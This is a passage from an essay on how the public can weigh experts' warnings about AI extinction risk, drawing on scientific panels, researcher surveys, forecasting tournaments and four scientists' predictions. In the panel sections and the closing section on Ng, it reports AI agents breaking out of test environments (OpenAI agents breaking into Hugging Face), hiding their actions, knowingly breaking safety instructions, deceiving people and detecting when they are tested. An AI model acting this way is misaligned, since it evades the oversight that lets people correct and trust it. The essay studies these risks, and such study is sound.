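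Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's AI ethics team, suggested that people who fear extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape more ordinary harms. In *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observed that many leaders of the work on present harms were women, people of colour or LGBTQ. According to a United Nations scientific panel, 88 percent of leading AI researchers are male. A public that listens to the most decorated researchers will therefore hear mainly from men, whatever the merits of their warnings. An institution can correct this by choosing people from many backgrounds and asking all of them for evidence.

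### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the first such institution, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), states that more than 100 AI experts contributed to it and had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member of an advisory panel.

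The process limits what any government or scientist can do with the report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. The report summarises published research and recommends no particular policy, so Bengio cannot use it to call for the treaties he wants.

The report also describes disagreements among experts. According to Computer Weekly, the interim edition of May 2024 set out differing opinions on how likely extreme risks such as loss of control are. The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report did not state how many experts held each view or what evidence would change their minds.

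The February 2026 edition found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models were increasingly able to detect testing, so tests might miss dangerous abilities. The edition is considerably more cautious than Bengio is in interviews, which suggests that the other experts and the rules restrain him.

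### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established a larger body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from all regions of the world, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

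In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make costly decisions but may get it too late to act. This is the main difficulty with Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed standard. A government that must wait until it can justify a restriction to every reasonable person may not be able to act in time against a danger that arrives quickly.

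The panel then examined a real incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation, which is close to LeCun's explanation. It adds the more serious concern that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

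That answer is more useful than a percentage because it separates what happened from what might happen, and other researchers can dispute each part. Incidents like this one may eventually help researchers estimate the risk from AI, as small impacts help them estimate the risk from asteroids. For now, nobody knows how the frequency of small failures relates to the chance of a fatal one.

The panel has been less open about its own workings. It is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but in its July report it says only that members broadly agree and that nobody has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures the disagreements one would expect among 40 experts. They also complain that the report gives far more space to catastrophic risk than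 to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. The panel has not published a method for choosing topics, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose this emphasis by weighing the evidence or by following those members.

Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests either. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Germany, together with Canada, has also funded Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. A declaration of interests would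 let readers judge whether these ties matter.

Part of the problem dates from the panel's founding, when governments could not agree on detailed rules and passed a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), all member states decide the rules on conflicts of interest and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The UN does not review or approve the AI panel's findings, which gives the scientists more freedom but also leaves more to the judgment of the people in charge.

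### Bengio's place in the institutions

Both bodies rely on Bengio's prestige for attention, though they were meant to draw their authority from evidence and process. The UN's page *Panel Members* introduces him as a Turing Award winner and the world's most cited computer scientist. A law firm's summary of the International AI Safety Report, in Inside Privacy, also mentions his Turing Award before describing the other experts. Researchers from Mila, the institute he founded, contributed to the UN report as well.

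His position can also make it hard to tell his opinions from the panel's findings. On 23 September 2026, two days after the panel published its work on the Hugging Face incident, Bengio told diplomats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that they faced an "unprecedented threat". The panel had not made so strong a claim. A diplomat who heard the speech could easily have taken it for the panel's conclusion, even though panel members serve in a personal capacity.

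But a report can rely on a famous chair for attention without relying on him for its findings. Both bodies have published conclusions milder than Bengio's own, and a reader can look up the studies they cite. His influence on the choice of topics is harder to rule out. The chair had "ultimate responsibility" for the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). A new chair would be a good test of whether the report's authority depends on Bengio, who has been its only chair so far. The IPCC has had several chairs, most of whom the public could not name, and its reports still carry weight.

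### Anderson's criteria

Someone who can't judge the research still has to decide whether to believe a scientist or a panel. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a procedure for this in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She had climate change in mind, and thinks ordinary citizens with internet access can apply it.

Anderson first ranks people by expertise, from laypeople, to scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers in the relevant field, to that field's leaders. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked data or misleading claims. She also asks whether the experts inquire responsibly, and gives less credibility to people who avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim without answering its critics. Finally, she checks whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

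How the scientists rank in expertise depends on the field. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng all rank near the top in machine learning, but only Bengio is clearly active in AI safety research. This is a reason to trust him more now than in early 2023, if one accepts that AI safety is a field with real experts.

Conflicts of interest are easy to find. LeCun runs an AI company, Ng has AI investments and businesses, and Bengio's nonprofit raises money to solve the problem he warns about. Hinton has had fewer such ties since he left Google. These ties don't show that any of them is dishonest. Anderson's test works better against people who have deceived the public before.

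The scientists differ more on the test of responsible inquiry. Bengio has answered his critics' objections one by one in writing. Ng published his steps and probabilities, so anyone can substitute their own. LeCun replied when Stuart Russell challenged his argument about the drive to dominate, but he was still making that argument five years later. Hinton has given his reasons many times, mostly in talks and interviews, which nobody reviews before the public hears them.

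The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel do well on expertise, and they do better than any single scientist on exposure to criticism from colleagues. The UN panel does badly on conflicts of interest as long as its members don't publish declarations.

On climate change, Anderson's last step gives a clear result because the great majority of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Experts disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction, so the step gives a layperson no answer to that question. The step is more useful for the narrower claim that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI systems. Hinton made much the same claim in 2023, and a citizen can now cite a report by 40 experts from around the world instead of him. But because the panel did not record its disagreements, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 40 accept that finding without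 reservations.

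## Whether machine learning researchers judge AI risk better than others

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng are four of many thousands of machine learning researchers. Someone who would rather defer to the field than to its most famous members needs to know what the others believe, and whether researchers are good at judging this kind of danger. Surveys show fairly well what they believe. Their judgment is harder to test because nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but the forecasters in one tournament also made short-term predictions, and some of these can now be scored.

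### What researchers believe

AI Impacts, the group that tested arguments on the American public, ran its largest survey of researchers in October 2023. It emailed people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 each. About 15 percent of those it reached, 2,778 people, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports how likely they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which is close to the AI risk claim. Each person saw at most one of three wordings of the question.

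| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers to the first wording and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A quarter of the researchers gave 19 percent or more. Hinton's public figure of 20 percent is high for the field but not unusual, and some researchers share Ng's view that the risk is practically zero. Someone who defers to the typical researcher would put the risk at about 5 percent, but the survey gives no reason to think most researchers are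 close to that figure.

The median estimate was twice as high for the second wording as for the first, when it should have been lower. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. No individual gave contradictory answers, because each person saw only one wording. But AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs. Many researchers evidently have no settled estimate and form one when they read the question. Naming a specific danger seems to raise that estimate, which fits Ng's point that people overestimate disasters they can easily picture.

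Wording made an even larger difference to forecasts of timing. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that AI would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues think such gaps suggest that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide, and they describe their respondents as experts in AI research without unusual skill at forecasting. They also cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

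The survey gives a rough idea of whether Hinton and Bengio influenced their colleagues. AI Impacts asked the first question in 2022, before ChatGPT, and again five months after the 2023 statement. The median was 5 percent both times, and the mean rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, even though the forecast date for AI that does every task better than people moved 13 years earlier over the same period. Only 149 people answered the question in 2022, too few to reveal a small change. LeCun and Ng may also have reassured some researchers while Hinton and Bengio alarmed others. But if large numbers of researchers had deferred to Hinton and Bengio, the average should have risen more.

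Since 85 percent of the people AI Impacts reached did not take part, those who did may have been unusually worried. To check, the group looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry, women and people with at least 1,000 citations were all about a third less likely than average to respond. The shortage of highly cited researchers matters most here, because they are the ones with prestige. Among those who did respond, however, the number of citations had no significant effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform people. Academics and industry researchers also gave the same median for extinction, 5 percent. Nor did campaigners dominate the sample, since only about 10 percent had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. (Bengio was one of the respondents, but one answer among 1,321 cannot move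 a median.)

When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55 percent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can think this and still put the risk at 5 percent, but these answers make the survey a poor basis for saying that the field endorses the public's fears.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of researchers wanted AI to progress more slowly and 38 percent wanted it to progress faster. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an answer, so part of the difference could come from the question. Wanting to slow down is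 also a judgment about policy, which researchers can reach without raising their estimates of extinction risk.

People who ask a chatbot about the risk receive much more uniform answers than the researchers gave. Kauk put the survey's first question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models referred to experts, surveys or similar sources in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written. A user who trusts such an answer is indirectly deferring to experts, and will probably think the experts agree far more than they do.

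### Specialists in AI risk

Yampolskiy complains that most AI researchers are the wrong experts. An alternative is to ask people who study AI's harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 of them from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity is useful in a field with so many famous figures, because a laureate on the panel can persuade the others only with reasons. Participants can still move towards the majority view, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that they reached it independently.

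The panel estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years. If companies and governments carried on as before, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of them, including 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Even if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the estimate was at least 5 percent for all 24.

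Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to six Hurricane Katrinas, which implies that one such hurricane would pass the financial threshold. The study is not evidence that experts expect humanity to lose control within five years.

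The panel's estimates are also high compared with those of other experts. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, but at most a 25 percent chance by 2031. The Delphi panel had given almost as high a probability to dangerous capabilities alone, by 2030 and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50.

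Part of this gap comes from method. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and they include damage that is hard to count in deaths or dollars. Selection probably explains some of the rest. Some Delphi participants volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists in risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. A government that defers to experts can therefore get quite different answers depending on which ones it asks.

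### What researchers know about AI safety

If machine learning researchers have not studied the arguments about AI's dangers, there is less reason to defer to them, whether they are worried or not. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested how familiar they were with the basic ideas. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or on AI safety.

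Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern. Many of the 77 percent could therefore agree with LeCun and Ng, who both want engineers to make AI safe.

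Field asked about several terms from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea behind Hinton's warning and Russell's coffee robot that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. That leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. Field writes in the paper's summary that only 21 percent had heard of the term, but the detailed results do not support this, since people who knew a little about it had also heard of it.

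Researchers who don't know the term may still know the idea. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice as many as knew the term well. A researcher may also, like LeCun, know the idea thoroughly and reject it.

The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15 percent thought people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 41 percent of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

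Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, a layperson should discount the views of researchers who have not read it, and reading more would make a typical researcher more worried. But worry could also lead people to read more, because those who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the worry silly stop early. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in its survey. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9 percent among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5 percent among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may have prompted the thinking.

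The safety researchers in Field's sample make the pattern harder to interpret. There were at most ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven answered the questions about their beliefs. On a five-point scale, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A few very worried people who know the vocabulary from their work could produce much of such a weak correlation. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts, so each group had gaps in the other's subject.

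Field included a small experiment to test whether reading about AI risk changes people's views. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Worry rose slightly, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

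This result is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, roughly 20 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. Bengio had known Russell's argument for years before he acted on it. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, and Field observes that arguments backed by an expert were generally better received. But the texts also differed in content and tone. Field would have had to show the same text with and without Russell's name to learn whether researchers defer to it.

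### Experts and superforecasters

Knowing a subject and forecasting well are different skills, and one study compared people selected for each. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others specialised in threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Participants estimated the chance of many events, some a few years away and others as late as 2100, and debated their estimates with one another. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

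Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the experts' median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. After months of discussion, the experts' median was still about eight times as high.

This gap may exist because the experts understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed. Alternatively, the superforecasters may have known from long practice that dramatic events usually don't happen, while the experts may have chosen to study a danger because it already worried them. The tournament shows that people selected for knowledge of the threats gave higher estimates than people selected for forecasting skill, but it cannot show which group was right about 2100.

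By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them. Its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts answering questions in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend.

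Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The next table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
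| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A likelihood ratio measures how much these results should raise someone's trust in the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65 in the experts' favour. But they were not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3. The experts deserve somewhat more trust on how fast AI advances, though they too gave each result less than a 50% chance.

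The results are much weaker evidence about extinction. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument mainly doubted its later, less technical premises, and someone who underestimated how well AI would do on a mathematics test may still be right about those. Faster progress than expected is still a reason for the superforecasters to raise their 0.38 percent estimate, since they presumably thought there was a good chance that sufficiently capable AI would not exist for a long time.

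The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about existential risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy does not help in choosing between the 3 and 0.38 percent estimates. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a good forecasting record does not carry over to predicting extinction. However, many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy, so the institute could have missed a modest connection. The next large batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

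The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On questions like these, a listener would do better to trust the median of a large group than any one member, even a famous scientist. The median does not remove errors that everyone shares, such as the low expectations for AI. Nobody knows whether the errors in estimates of extinction mostly cancel out or are shared.

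### Forecasts since 2025

The 0.38 percent estimate covers only one extreme outcome, and the tournament that produced it ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so it is not a reliable guide to what superforecasters think now and does not show that they consider AI harmless. They no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the superforecasters' median as 2028 and the experts' as 2030. The superforecasters also saw a 70 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 percent.

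The experts in the 2026 survey thought the danger depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The institute asked them how likely AI was to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. Machine learning researchers know more than most people about which of these outcomes is more likely, so their knowledge is relevant to estimating the overall risk. But the tournament's experts had underestimated progress, and if researchers still do, their estimates of the danger may also be too low. Some forecasters disagreed that fast progress would be so deadly, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before one of this size occurred.

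People who are very worried about AI do not necessarily exaggerate its short-term progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse predictions that 421 volunteers made for 2025. Most were early in their careers, and three quarters thought AI that outperformed people at every task would have more than a 10 percent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on a test of very hard mathematics (40 percent, against an actual 40.7) and on a set of machine learning research problems. They were too high on one test of programming and too low on a test of hacking. People who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

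The volunteers were less accurate about what AI would do in the world. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annual revenues of $16 billion, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk of its models helping people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. These are only a few questions, and the volunteers had chosen to take part. But the large errors about revenue and public opinion fit the argument that knowledge of machine learning helps less when a forecast depends on how people respond to AI.

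## How the four scientists' own predictions have turned out

Forecasts by large groups do not help a layperson choose between Hinton and LeCun. Goldman considered the experts' own track records the most promising guide to such a choice. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng have discussed the future of AI for a decade or more, mostly in talks and interviews, and enough time has passed to check some of what they said.

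| Scientist and date | Prediction | What would refute it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists in 5 years, perhaps 10 | Radiologists still do better in 2021, or in 2026 | Wrong for 2021; true of some scans by 2026 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Nobody needs to train more radiologists | Demand for new radiologists holds up | Wrong |
| Hinton, before 2023 | AI smarter than people is 30 to 50 years away or more | It arrives sooner | Not due; he withdrew it in 2023 |
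| Bengio, before 2023 | Human-level AI is decades to centuries away | It arrives sooner | Not due; he withdrew it in 2023 |
| Bengio, August 2023 | Human-level AI will arrive in 5 to 20 years (90 percent confident) | It arrives before 2028 or after 2043 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Learning to fill in missing data is the best route to machine intelligence | Other methods produce the main advances | Largely right for text |
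| LeCun, May 2024 | Language models will never reason and plan like people | They solve hard problems that require both | Hard to defend for mathematics and software |
| Ng, February 2015 | Human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms | The algorithms of 2015 are enough | Partly right |
| Ng, February 2015 | AI that turns evil may be hundreds or thousands of years away | It appears much sooner | Not due |

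### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton made his best-known prediction in 2016 at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff. He said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

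The economist Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates the prediction in Hinton's remark from the advice. Gans considers the prediction, that AI would take over the diagnosis of images, to be within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals work, which Hinton knew much less about.

The advice was clearly wrong. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the average American radiologist's pay at $571,000 in 2025. If training programmes had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals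 would now lack several years' worth of new radiologists.

The prediction about images is harder to score. Deep learning did not surpass radiologists by 2021. Gans writes that even in 2025, most programs looked for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work.

In September 2026 Alibaba's research institute and a Chinese university hospital published a system that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs. The Paper, a Chinese news site, reports that the developers tested it against 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. On average it did better than 23 of them, and the other three, all senior radiologists, did slightly better than it. For this kind of scan, the ten-year version of Hinton's prediction came roughly true. But abdominal CT is only one part of radiology, and doctors normally also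 consider a patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results.

A participant in the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed in advance that Hinton's prediction should count as correct only if deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, except where the law requires a doctor. The prediction fails this stricter test. Another participant pointed out that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures, which are much harder to automate.

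According to Gans, diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. In the Chinese study, radiologists using the system took 30.7 percent less time to read a scan. If a radiologist saved that much on a third of the job, the total time saved would be about 10 percent, and an 11 percent increase in work would offset it.

Hinton now gives a similar explanation. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he says cheaper readings led to more scans, so demand for radiologists did not fall. He also admits he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student who did not particularly like people and had found work that consisted only of interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

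Even that would not make his advice right. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Hospitals would need trained people to check the AI as long as it makes mistakes that matter.

This case supports the critics who say that knowing how to build AI does not teach anyone what it will do to society. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors studied what radiologists do and listed five tasks that people would keep, at least in the short and medium term. They judged the future of the job better than Hinton did, although Gans admits that he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. However, Hinton was wrong about AI as well as hospitals, since the technology did not meet his five-year date.

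### Hinton and Bengio on human-level AI

Hinton expected AI to change radiology sooner than it has, but he now thinks human-level AI will come sooner than he had expected. A Center for AI Safety newsletter quotes him saying in 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Bengio had expected it to take decades or centuries.

Neither of these predictions has failed yet, because fewer than 30 years have passed since they were made. Hinton and Bengio abandoned them when language models gained abilities that they had expected to take much longer. Bengio's new prediction was that human-level AI would probably arrive 5 to 20 years after August 2023, which means August 2028 at the earliest. If it arrives before then, both of his predictions will have been too late.

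Bengio's earlier view is known mainly from his own later accounts, so its date and wording are less certain than those of Hinton's remark on radiologists. Bengio and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, were on stage with Hinton when he made that remark in 2016, and Gans recalls that nobody objected. Counting Bengio's silence as a prediction would be unfair, since people on stage leave many remarks unchallenged.

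Bengio expects AI agents to misbehave more as they become more capable, a prediction about danger that people will be able to check. If much stronger agents behave better under the same kind of training, his error will bear more directly on the AI risk claim than a wrong date for human-level AI would.

### LeCun on language models

LeCun was right about the importance of self-supervised learning. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "our best shot" at machine intelligence. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by filling in hidden parts of its data, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Language models get most of their knowledge this way, by predicting the next word.

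He expected the greatest benefits outside language, though. In the same interview he said that people overrate language as a basis of intelligence, and he was hoping for systems that learn from video. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he admits that he did not expect the method to succeed mainly with language, and that he was surprised such a simple form of prediction works so well for text.

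LeCun did much worse at predicting what language models could not do. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that they would never reason and plan like people. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* quotes him as saying they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term".

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents, which run on language models, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer checked the proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that a mathematician compared the achievement to the chess computer Deep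 Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov.

If solving a problem that had defeated generations of mathematicians does not count as reasoning, it is hard to say what result would prove LeCun wrong. Someone could still deny that the agents reasoned *like people*. Mathematicians value a proof partly for what it teaches them, and Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, found that they had learned little from the agents' proof. LeCun has since made an exception for mathematics and software that his 2024 claim, as reported, did not include.

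Yann LeCun argues that a language model's mistakes accumulate with each word, which can be tested by how well models do on long tasks. *Ask HN*, a March 2025 forum post by vessenes, summarises his view as saying that the problem has no mathematical fix. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

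If models still had a one-in-two chance of failing in each hour of a task, as they did in March 2025, they would complete a 27-hour task about once in 134 million attempts. They now complete such tasks about half the time, so they must make far fewer mistakes, correct more of them, or both. The comparison is rough because METR has introduced new and harder tasks. METR (2026) also cautioned in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. But even if the true figure were five hours rather than 27, errors would not be accumulating as LeCun's argument requires.

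Some of LeCun's other claims have held up better. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that AI will never reach human-level intelligence "by just training on text". Nobody has refuted this, and developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, from March 2024, he points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old learns to fill a dishwasher on the first try. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but their software needed far more than 20 hours of practice. His 2022 remark that AI has less common sense than a house cat can't be scored, because there is no agreed test of a cat's common sense.

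### Ng on Mars and on jobs

Ng's best-known remark comes from Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the news site Fusion first published in February 2015. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, or perhaps thousands for AI, but that nobody could work on it productively yet. He repeated the comparison in March 2016 and in 2017, when he told Stanford's business school that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years (Stanford GSB, 2017).

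These statements are hard to refute. Ng said "maybe" and "I don't know", and by 2017 he was applying the long estimate to sentience, which an AI system would not need to be dangerous. In 2026 it is also too early to judge a prediction about the next few centuries.

His advice about research is easier to judge, and it has held up poorly. Researchers can now study real agents that deceive people or break out of their test environments, so work on controlling AI no longer has to be speculative. In 2023 Ng asked Congress to fund studies of how AI might cause a catastrophe, which would make little sense if the danger were as remote as overpopulation on Mars. He could reply that such work was unproductive in 2015, when there was little to study. But he was still using the Mars comparison in 2017, and gave no sign that the situation might change within ten years.

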